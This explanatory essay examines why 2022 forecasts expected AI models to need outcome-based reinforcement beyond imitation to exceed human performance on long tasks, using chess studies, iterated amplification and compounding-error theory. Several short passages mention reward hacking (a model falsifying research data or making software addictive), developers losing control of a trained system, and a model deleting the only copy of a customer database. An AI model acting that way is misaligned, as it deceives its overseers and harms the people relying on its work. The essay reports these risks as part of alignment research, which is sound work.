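# Why superhuman performance on long tasks was expected to need outcome-based reinforcement as well as imitation

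## What did the forecasts of 2022 expect, and on what argument?

Developers have two main ways of teaching AI models to act. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce what people did or wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. 2022 forecasts of powerful AI commonly predicted that developers would first use imitation to bring a model to roughly human competence, then use reinforcement on hard tasks to take it further. At least part of the score would depend on how well the work turned out.

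Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest account in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. By "transformative AI" she meant systems that set off an explosion in science and technology. She argued that a developer who used this recipe with only the obvious safety measures would probably lose control of the resulting system. The recipe was her starting point, and she spent far more effort on its consequences than on whether it would work.

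### The basic concepts in one example

Suppose a company wants a model to write a replacement for its old billing software, a job that would take a skilled engineer a month, or about 160 working hours. The job consists of thousands of small actions, such as opening a file, changing a line, running a test, or asking a colleague what a database field means. The model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.

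Training starts with prediction. In pretraining, the model learns to guess the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing, which includes code, manuals and programmers' complaints about each other's code. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th piece of a document and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, training looks for the weights that make

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

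as small as possible. The penalty is low wherever the model gave a high probability to the piece that really came next: a probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to whether code runs. Where programmers usually make a certain mistake, a good prediction contains the mistake.

Next, the company records engineers at work on billing projects. The model learns from these demonstrations with almost the same formula, but it predicts the engineer's next action from everything on the screen up to that moment, instead of the next piece of text from the earlier text. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

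In reinforcement learning the company hands the project to the model. One complete attempt, from the first command to the last score, is an episode. A reward $r_t$ can arrive at any step, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. In the billing project almost every $r_t$ could be zero until the end, when the company runs the new software on last year's orders and counts the wrong invoices. A score that depends on that count is an outcome-based reward. The company could instead ask a senior engineer to score the plan and each change to the code for how sound they look, without waiting for a single invoice. That is process supervision, which the research organisation Ought recommended in *Supervise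 Process, not Outcomes*.

Imitation comes before reinforcement because a model that starts with random keystrokes will never produce working billing software, so every attempt scores zero and there is nothing to reinforce. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that imitation is useful for getting the success rate above zero. After that, he writes, practitioners generally prefer a model to learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

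A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps or in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. A model with a one-hour horizon would be far from able to complete the billing project unless somebody split it into smaller tasks.

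### Cotra's recipe

Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist or engineer can do at a computer. Alex receives an image of a screen and outputs a keystroke or mouse movement.

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. Cotra expected a lot from this stage. A model can be fairly good at many genres of text by using crude statistics, and very good at one narrow genre by memorising it. She reasoned that to be very good at all of them, it has to learn deeper regularities, such as how cause and effect work, and that these carry over to new situations.

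Alex then learns to imitate the action a person would take after a given series of screens. The data could come from screen recordings and logged keystrokes on Magma employees' laptops. Cotra expected this training to get Alex only as far as doing roughly the sorts of things people do at a computer.

The last stage is episodic reinforcement learning on a wide range of hard tasks, which Magma's engineers choose so that the skills will transfer to real research. Her examples of rewards combine two kinds of judgement.

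| Task | Reward for the result | Reward for how the work looks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics puzzles | How close the answer is to correct, and how fast it comes | |
| Games such as chess or StarCraft | Score, or probability of winning | Whether experts find the play sensible |
| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs, and whether it has bugs | Style and good practice |
| Answering questions | | Whether evaluators believe the answer is truthful and helpful |
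| Business advice | How things go when people act on the advice | How promising the ideas sound |
| Research after release | Efficiency of the chips Alex designs, performance of the models it trains, success of its hypotheses in experiments, money earned per day | Further human feedback |

Cotra expected training to shift from human judgement towards measured results, but not to switch completely. Before release, much of Alex's training signal comes from human opinion, which is why she called the recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks". The measures least dependent on opinion, profit and chip efficiency, come in after release, when copies of Alex do real research and Magma keeps training on their performance. Once the copies work faster than anyone can follow, Magma's researchers can no longer tell whether a particular decision was good, so they rely on crude observations such as whether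 profits are rising.

She called this a baseline because every part of it already existed. Developers had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word, trained the StarCraft player AlphaStar by imitation before reinforcement, and used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Magma would add greater scale and harder, more varied tasks.

### What she assumed

One of the two assumptions behind Cotra's recipe, human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), is that "HFDT scales far". This means that using larger models and harder tasks, without changing strategy, would eventually produce systems that can advance science on their own. She found this plausible enough to examine but said she would not defend it. She noted that it could fail because the necessary model might cost too much, developers might not manage to build enough challenging tasks, or the optimisation itself might run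 into trouble.

The "racing forward" assumption holds that Magma tries to train the most powerful model it can. Cotra wrote that a racing developer would not stop at training a model to imitate what a person would do in various situations, because Magma wants systems that are far more capable than people and reach goals in ways people cannot anticipate. She took for granted that imitation could not produce such systems. She adopted the racing assumption to make the analysis clear, without claiming it was true, and she did not think the scenario as a whole was the most likely future. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and systems that learned mostly on the job.

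Other writers of the time made similar assumptions. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, used Magma and its recipe as background and asked what the company could do about the danger. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assumed a model that learns first by prediction and then by reinforcement on a wide range of computer tasks, with rewards that reflect human feedback.

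The agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of their reasoning belongs to one line of thought that goes back to papers Paul Christiano and others wrote in 2017 and 2018. Karnofsky was Cotra's manager and wrote largely from conversations with her, Christiano and Carl Shulman. Cotra named Christiano as the biggest influence on her views on the subject. Ngo and his co-authors cite Cotra's report.

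### The limits of demonstration, 2017 and 2018

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, began with behaviour that people can recognise but cannot perform. Nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a very un-human body, yet anybody can see whether it is doing a backflip. Their method has three parts, which run side by side. A model acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for the first. If $R(A)$ is the total reward that the second network assigns to clip $A$, then it predicts that the person will prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability

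$$\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}.$$

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the model's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip. This established that people can train a model by judging its behaviour instead of demonstrating what to do. But the clips they judged were two seconds long and could be assessed at a glance, which isn't possible with a month of software engineering.

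A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the general point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, except that a machine can carry out human sequences of actions faster, more reliably and more consistently. They also pointed out that a record of actions leaves out much of the thinking. A log of the billing project would show that the engineer switched databases on the ninth day, but not the half-remembered failure at a previous job that prompted the change.

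Leike and colleagues expected demonstrations to fall short of strongly superhuman performance and thought rewards could go further. Their reason was credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the credit for a final result. Somebody who demonstrates a task must already know which actions lead to success, while somebody who only judges results can leave that to the learning algorithm. They openly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compared this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They said the assumption can fail, for example when the whole output is a yes or a no, because judging it is then as hard as answering the question, unless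 the judge also asks for an explanation.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were more doubtful that people could judge the results. They described some tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, as beyond human scale, meaning that one person can neither do them nor take in enough to tell whether a machine did them well. They said a person might judge the result after several years by looking at economic growth, but thought such feedback very slow to learn from. They proposed a form of imitation rather than a better reward. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model learns to imitate this whole process, and the cycle repeats with the stronger model. The model therefore imitates something more capable than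 itself, and possibly more capable than any one person. The method worked on five toy problems, but a fixed program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments leave open whether people can split real work in this way.

### The argument in five premises

The following argument for outcome rewards combines what Cotra and the earlier papers state with what they assume, since none of them lays out the full case step by step.

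1. A model that learns only by imitation stops near human level.
2. The work that matters most, such as research, engineering or running a company, is long.
3. Demonstrations of superhuman work at that length do not exist.
4. People or instruments can judge the results of such work even where nobody can demonstrate it.
5. Developers who want more than human performance will therefore reward results.

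A model that learned only from human records and then did better work than the best people in them, not just faster or steadier work, would be evidence against a ceiling on imitation. Tom Cunningham (2023) argues against the ceiling in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* and notes how little had been written about the question. "Near human level" is also a loose phrase, because a model that combined the knowledge of a thousand specialists might beat every one of them using only what people had already written down.

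The claim about length would be weaker if long tasks could be divided into short ones. A month of work makes 320 half-hour pieces. If ordinary engineers can demonstrate each piece, and people can also demonstrate how to combine them, then nobody needs a month-long demonstration. Cotra acknowledged a version of this objection in Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialised systems, none of which plans well outside its own narrow field. She still thought her baseline recipe would produce broad planners, because Magma would deliberately train for long-range planning. Large economic or scientific gains from systems that can manage only short tasks would support the objection.

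If people are the only demonstrators, there are almost by definition no superhuman demonstrations. But a team with plenty of time can produce better work than one engineer in a hurry, and a model assisted by many copies of itself can produce better work than the model alone. A large stock of excellent month-long projects from such sources would count against the premise that superhuman demonstrations don't exist, unless the projects were selected by outcome. If the company collects a thousand attempts and imitates only the ten whose invoices came out right, the selection acts as an outcome-based reward.

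Judging results looks easiest where the test is physical. Karnofsky imagines an AI system that gives people incomprehensible instructions for building a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as any existing one. People follow them, the panel works, and they reinforce the behaviour. Anyone with a meter can check the design, even though no one could have demonstrated it. Karnofsky tells the story as a warning, because nobody in it understands what they are building, but it shows why the premise is attractive. The premise is weak because a measurement can differ from what people want it to capture. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for novel scientific findings might earn the most by falsifying data, and one rewarded for widely used software might do so by making it addictive. This is reward hacking, a high score obtained in a way that nobody intended. If scores on long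 tasks kept rising while the work itself did not improve, that would be evidence against the premise. It would also fail for tasks whose results arrive too late or are too ambiguous to train on.

Some later evidence suggests that performance on long tasks depends heavily on whether the results can be checked. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the 50% time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks; its author had expected a factor of about four. A month-long billing project that can be tested against last year's invoices is close to this kind of task. The gap is consistent with models learning most where results can be checked, but it does not prove that training is the cause, because a model can also test and correct its work while doing a checkable task.

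The conclusion about developers is a forecast of behaviour, and the clearest evidence against it would be leading companies that stopped at imitation, or that passed human level on long tasks by some other means. The second possibility reveals a gap in the argument. Even if the first four premises are true, developers will reward results only if no other method works at a similar cost. In 2022 there were at least three other candidates: imitating better sources, searching among many candidate answers at run time, and rating each step. Cotra discussed some more expensive forms of supervision in her *Appendices*, mainly as safety measures. She observed there that acquiring knowledge might be much easier than explaining it to people, and that developers would then feel strong pressure to cut corners and return to the baseline.

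## Does imitating human text stop at human level?

The argument for a ceiling on imitation is that pretraining penalises a model for assigning low probability to human text, so the best possible model writes exactly what people would write. That conclusion holds only for what the model writes when asked to continue human text. The model may have knowledge or abilities that never appear in those continuations.

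### Where the ceiling comes from

Take a context $c$, such as a half-written program. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that a person's next piece of text is $x$, and let $q(x\mid c)$ be the probability the model gives it. The model's average penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\log q(x\mid c) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x\mid c)\log p(x\mid c) \;+\; \sum_x p(x\mid c)\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}.$$

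The first term on the right is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable people are in that context and does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from people, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The lowest penalty training can reach is therefore the entropy, and only a model that gives every continuation its true human frequency reaches it.

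Suppose that at one point in billing programs, people write the correct line 70% of the time and a familiar bug 30% of the time. A model that reproduces those percentages has an average penalty of 0.61, which equals the entropy. A model that programs better, giving the correct line 99% probability and the bug 1%, has an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty is large whenever the human author wrote the bug. Further training would make this better model produce the bug more often.

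The result carries over to whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Given the first page of a billing project, a perfect model would produce finished projects of every quality, in the same proportions as the people who might have written that page. Its average score on any measure of the finished work would therefore equal theirs. So the ceiling is lower than "human level" suggests, because it is set by the average author in that context rather than the best one.

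Chess illustrates the entropy floor. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Maia-3, to predict online players' moves from the position, the preceding moves and both players' ratings. On a test set of 884,049 positions, the largest version predicted 57.1% of moves, and a version about a sixteenth of the size predicted 55.4%. Some of the remaining 43% must be impossible for any model to predict, since two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

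Maia-3's network design does not limit it to human strength. Monroe and colleagues also used the design in Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learns from games the engine plays against itself, and some versions beat Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess program, in tournaments. Leela also searches ahead when it plays, so its strength doesn't come from the network alone. Still, the same design that learned to play like people from human games helped an engine play far better than people when trained on engine games.

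### What a model knows and what it shows

"Imitation stops at human level" can mean that a model cannot contain more knowledge than the people it copies, that it cannot do more than they can, or that it does not show more knowledge or skill than theirs when it continues their text. The derivation supports only the last of these claims. To assign the familiar bug its 30% probability, a model has to represent both the bug and the correct line, and the formula does not limit what else it represents. What the model can do also depends on how people prompt it, how they choose among its likely answers, and whether they retrain a small part of the network.

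In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge from behaviour in Maia-2, an earlier model of the same kind. Maia-2 takes a chess position and a rating, and predicts the move that a person with that rating would play, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which the model, with the same weights, blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one.

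They first trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings, so the "beginner" setting evidently had not erased the concepts. The researchers then retrained only the last layer of the network, 8.2% of its parameters, to choose the best move. On new positions at the lowest ratings, the network chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%.

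A model that plays like a beginner can therefore hold most of what it needs to play much better. But the researchers trained the last layer towards moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest rating setting. They recovered ability that the beginner setting had hidden, and did not test whether the model knew more than the strongest players in the data. Each retrained layer also specialised in one concept and helped much less on positions that depended on another.

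So in the billing project, a buggy program is weak evidence about what the model has learned. The model may have included the bug because it predicted that a person would.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the idea that imitating human text stops at human level. He argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what somebody will write can take more intelligence than writing it.

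His clearest example is a list in which each line gives a number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. To write the line "10,403, 101, 103", a person only has to choose two primes, multiply them, and put the product first. Predicting the rest of the line from "10,403" requires finding the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no publicly known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer. The correct continuation contains no randomness, so the formula's entropy term is zero and the model's entire penalty is divergence, which a better predictor could remove.

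More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which perhaps nobody could have guessed in advance. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict piece by piece, with a fixed amount of computation for each piece. The model also has to predict human errors. An actress playing a careless person has to know which mistakes that person would make, but she need not be careless herself. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against the belief that a model trained on human text can be no more capable than the smartest people who wrote it.

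Critics in the comments accepted the conclusion but rejected part of the reasoning. They argued that how hard a task is to do perfectly is very weak evidence of what a real model will learn. Many people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they learn to do it. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the penalty most for the capacity used. Given a list of large products, a model may spread its probability over many numbers and use its capacity for grammar instead. The critics also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks with no upper limit on performance, such as predicting everything they will see and hear.

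Defenders replied that the argument was only about whether the training objective stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches human ability. Critics agreed that it doesn't. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the models of the time obviously would not factor large numbers. His argument leaves open at what level a model of a given size, trained on a given body of text, will stop improving.

A model can also learn a skill without always using it. A model that had learned to factor numbers would do so when continuing a list of correct factors, but it would predict guesses when continuing the homework of a student who guesses.

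By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to read web text and guess each next token. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same kind of text, and a model with 125 million parameters, small even for 2022, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

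Part of the gap came from the format, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second test, 54 people gave odds for one continuation over another. They again did worse than small models, but the researchers thought this was partly because people had trouble giving accurate odds, and said they had no precise measure of human performance.

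The same small models wrote much less coherent text than people. Shlegeris and colleagues attributed this to a difference between the tasks. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the plausible ones, including names and facts that few readers know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have beaten people at prediction because they had more general knowledge, and that good predictors can still be poor planners. The experiment rules out a human-level ceiling on prediction, but it also shows that a superhuman prediction score is weak evidence about whether a model could finish a month of engineering.

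### How averaging can beat the demonstrators

An imitator can do better than everyone it copies even without any hidden skill, provided the people it copies make different mistakes.

The probabilities a model learns do not settle what it outputs, because users can choose how to draw from them. The usual control is the temperature $T$. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $q_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

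$$\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

instead. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are. As $T$ falls towards zero, the likeliest option takes all the probability.

Suppose that in a position with three possible moves, every expert picks the best move half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A perfect imitator that samples at $T=1$ also finds the best move 50% of the time. This rises to 67% at $T=0.5$ and 89% at $T=0.25$, and approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero, even though no expert played perfectly. Taking the most likely move amounts to a majority vote, which works here because the experts' errors are split between two moves and they agree most often on the best one.

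Now suppose the experts share a misconception. They choose a tempting but bad move half the time, and the best move and one other move a quarter of the time each. An imitator that copies these frequencies finds the best move 25% of the time, but one that always takes the most likely move never finds it. Taking the most likely move amounts to a vote among the experts, so when their most common choice is wrong, the imitator does worse than they do.

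Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Transcendence*. If each expert is equally likely to supply any given example, a perfect imitator that samples at $T=1$ never beats the best expert, because its score is an average of theirs. At a low temperature, it can beat all of them if and only if always choosing the most likely option beats all of them.

They tested this on chess, using about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models with 50 million parameters on games by players rated at most 1000, at most 1300 and at most 1500. The training text contained only the written moves and the results, without board images, ratings or rules. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, divided among three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

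Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly exceed that rating. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because a weak player makes reasonable moves most of the time and then loses the game with one bad move, and different players make their bad moves in different positions.

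Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players it learned from played too similarly. In positions that occur often enough to compare, players in the 1500 group varied their moves less than those in the lower groups. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the gap between players rated 1500 and stronger ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only three groups of players. Averaging raised one model's rating from 1000 to about 1500 but no further, and the strongest people reach about 3000. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

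Missing information can produce a similar gain by accident. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) points out that earlier models trained to imitate human players do not receive the remaining clock time as an input. They learn a mixture of rushed and unhurried play, so they play too well when their human counterparts are running out of time. Adding the clock time as an input makes the model imitate people more accurately but play worse in these situations.

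### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for gains that remain even when experts share errors. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which a model could not have encountered before, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. Each expert knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest.

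When the experts' mistakes were independent, the model could outperform them by giving its most likely answer, in effect taking a vote among them. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly this way. When it sampled at $T=1$, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

Specialists can help even when laypeople share the same misconception. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If lawyers write 95% of the text about law and cryptographers write 95% of the text about cryptography, a model that merely samples from what it has read scores $0.95\times 0.9+0.05\times 0.1=86\%$. This works without a low temperature, but it requires people to write mostly about what they understand, the condition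 Abreu and colleagues derive. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model answered almost everything correctly when there were enough experts who kept to their own subjects.

Questions that no single expert could answer were much harder. These required two facts from different specialities, such as the birthplace of a person whom only another expert could identify. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers are common. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

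These results weaken the premise that imitation stops near human level, at least if "human level" means the level of any one person. A model that knew every database manual and avoided the slips that individual engineers make could beat each engineer in its training data at the billing project, using methods already in the data. Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover the discovery of new skills, which is what forecasters meant when they predicted models that advance science.

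Speed and scale are further advantages. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that a model which imitates a slow algorithm can handle problems far larger than the algorithm could practically solve. Similarly, a thousand tireless copies of an average engineer would be valuable to a developer even if their judgement were no better than the engineer's.

### Asking for excellent work

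The ceiling depends on the context, which developers can choose. If a document opens with the statement that the following program won a prize, the relevant average covers only people whose programs follow such statements, and they are presumably better than programmers in general.

Changing Maia-2's rating input changes how well it plays, without any retraining. On positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, it found the best move 14.4% of the time when the rating was set below 1200 and 89.4% of the time when it was set between 1800 and 1999. The selection exaggerates the difference, because they kept only positions where a higher rating fixes a blunder.

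The 2021 Decision Transformer turned this into a general method. It learns from recorded attempts in which each step is labeled with the total reward the attempt went on to collect from that point. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the label. Users then set the label to a high number, and the model predicts what someone about to score that highly would do. The training is ordinary imitation, but someone has to score the results first, so the method only partly replaces outcome rewards. A closely related method imitates only the successful attempts.

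High labels fail in at least three ways. One is that a label can be higher than any rating in the human data. Maia-3's design accepts any rating up to 5000, although the best human players reach about 3000. If a user enters 4000, the network will produce a move, but it has not trained on any human games played at that strength. It might extrapolate sensibly from lower ratings, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

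Another problem is that the labels don't separate the engineer's skill from luck. Suppose the billing records contain two approaches, a careful rewrite that always scores 80 and a reckless one that scores 100 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Every record labeled 100 comes from the reckless approach, so a model asked for 100 will use it and score 10 on average.

Finally, labels of quality in ordinary text are unreliable. Many people describe mediocre code as excellent, sometimes to advertise it. A good predictor learns what kind of code usually follows the word "excellent", including this mediocre code.

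### Imitating thoughts as well as words

A log of keystrokes leaves out the reasons behind them, as Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2018. An obvious response is to have engineers write down their thinking while they work. A model could then learn to reproduce that thinking directly, without having to infer it from their actions.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky thought it hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words or anything else people can read, which he considered an impoverished part of human thought. He allowed one exception, a system strong enough to contain some inner intelligence that works out what people are thinking. But that system would no longer work like imitated human thought, so it would lose the safety that made the idea attractive. Christiano, replying the same month, put the chance that imitating thoughts could compete with other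 ways of training nearer 50-50.

Neither of them had an experiment to settle it. Abreu and colleagues found that their model improved when it wrote down an intermediate fact, because it could then combine knowledge that it often failed to combine in a single pass. This slightly supports recording steps, but we can infer little from it about a month-long project, where much of what an engineer relies on is never written down. Reasoning written by other models is a different kind of source, because reinforcement may already have shaped it.

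In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised another difficulty in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. People change as they work. After three weeks on the billing project, an engineer understands the old system in a way she did not on the first day, and her later actions depend on that understanding. A trained model's weights are fixed, so to imitate her it must reproduce the effects of weeks of learning using only what it computes from the text so far.

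Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. A model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given a shelf of linear algebra textbooks to read and asked to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The concepts build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without knowing what multiplying matrices does. The network has a limited number of layers in which to work all this out, and it starts again from the same weights for every token. Adding its own notes to the context only gives it more text to interpret with those weights.

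One commenter replied that a model could write notes for itself that explain each new idea in a way its early layers can process quickly, leaving the later layers free to build on it. The notes carry the results of one pass into the next, so the number of layers does not limit the whole chain of reasoning. Byrnes answered that no explanation could be good enough to teach eigenvectors within a single pass.

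Nobody had run the experiment at the time of this exchange, and the achievements of recent models would not settle the disagreement, because developers trained those models with reinforcement too. If Byrnes is right, pure imitation stops below human level on long projects that require new concepts. The commenter also conceded something to the 2022 forecasts by doubting that pretraining alone would teach a model to write such notes and looking to reinforcement to do it.

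### Imitating a person who has help

Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, trains each new model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the previous model. Imitation still limits the model to the level of what it imitates, but that level rises. Suppose the first model, $M_0$, imitates a person who works alone for fifteen minutes. $M_1$ then imitates a person with five copies of $M_0$ as assistants, $M_2$ imitates a person with five copies of $M_1$, and so on. The derivation applies in every round, but $p$ now describes what an assisted person writes.

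If each person uses $k$ assistants, the amount of human work that $M_n$ stands in for is

$$1+k+k^2+\cdots+k^n$$

sessions. With five assistants and four rounds, this comes to 781 sessions of fifteen minutes, or about 195 hours. That is more than the 160 hours of the billing project, though nobody has demonstrated anything longer than a quarter of an hour. A few more rounds would exceed a working lifetime. No step in the procedure requires anybody to measure how a finished project turned out.

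In theory, then, iterated amplification can produce the superhuman demonstrations of long work that were assumed not to exist. The difficulty is in dividing the work. Some tasks, such as checking a thousand invoices, are easy to split up, but others require the person dividing them to have an understanding that only comes from having done much of the work. An engineer who spends a month with an old billing system gradually learns why it behaves as it does. It is unclear whether 781 people who each look at it for fifteen minutes and pass on written summaries could reach the same understanding. The toy problems of 2018 did not test this. Each model must also copy the assisted person closely, or errors from one round will carry into the next.

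### When the imitator cannot carry out the method

All these proposals assume that the model can do what it copies. Christiano gives a case in which it can't. An expert stacks blocks quickly, and 99% of the time the tower stays up. The imitator is clumsier, and when it stacks quickly the tower always falls. It could succeed by stacking slowly, but the expert never does, so no demonstration shows it how.

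Training an imitator to resemble an expert can even favour failure. If the expert always stacks blocks quickly and the tower collapses 1% of the time, an imitator that stacks quickly and fails resembles the expert more than one that stacks slowly and succeeds. The expert could slow down to set a better example, but would then have to find a method that suits the imitator's weaknesses, which may be harder than building the tower.

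The same mismatch could arise in software. A senior engineer who remembers the whole database may edit twenty files without taking notes. A model that copies this habit but lacks the engineer's memory will soon break something. It would do better to stop and write down what each table contains, which the engineer has no reason to demonstrate. Training that rewards working software would reinforce note-taking once the model tried it and it helped, even if the engineer never takes notes.

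## Why are long tasks hard to learn from demonstrations?

Recordings of a skilled engineer mostly show what to do when the work is going well. A model that copies her on the billing project will eventually make a mistake that she would not, and then has to continue from a situation that none of its demonstrations covers. It is more likely to err there, and each error takes it further from anything she recorded. Researchers call this compounding error. It is worse on longer tasks because they have more chances for a first mistake and more work afterward that the mistake can affect.

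### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, a bad step costs 1, and the learner's average error rate is $e$ in the situations that the expert reaches. The chance that the learner slips at all is then at most $eT$. After a slip it may never return to familiar ground, so up to $T$ steps can go wrong. The expected extra cost is at most

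$$eT\times T=eT^2.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, the chance of a slip is at most 10% and a slip can lead to up to 100 bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most 10. If each slip affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 0.1. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound rises to 1,000, which is every step in the task.

This is a worst case, but some simple tasks come close to it. If a model keeps a running record of whether a count is odd or even, one slip makes every later entry wrong until a second slip cancels it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen that fits this case. For the same $e$ and $T$, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong entries on average. Similarly, in the billing project, a model that wrongly decides on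 the second day that stored prices include tax may build a month of work on the error.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed collecting demonstrations where the learner needs them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), begins with ordinary imitation. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. A new policy is trained on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing game, where a human player supplied the steering corrections, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the moves.

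Its guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner starts the task and hands it to the expert partway through, postponing the handover by one step can add at most $u$, and only if the two would have acted differently at that step, so on average it adds at most $ue$. Going from a run entirely by the expert to one entirely by the learner takes $T$ postponements, so the learner's extra cost is at most $uTe$.

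If a mistake never sets the task back more than one step, $u$ is 1 and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If a mistake can set it back five steps, the bound is 0.5. If the expert cannot recover at all, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 10. For example, an engineer can usually undo a bad edit in minutes but cannot restore a customer database after the model has deleted the only copy.

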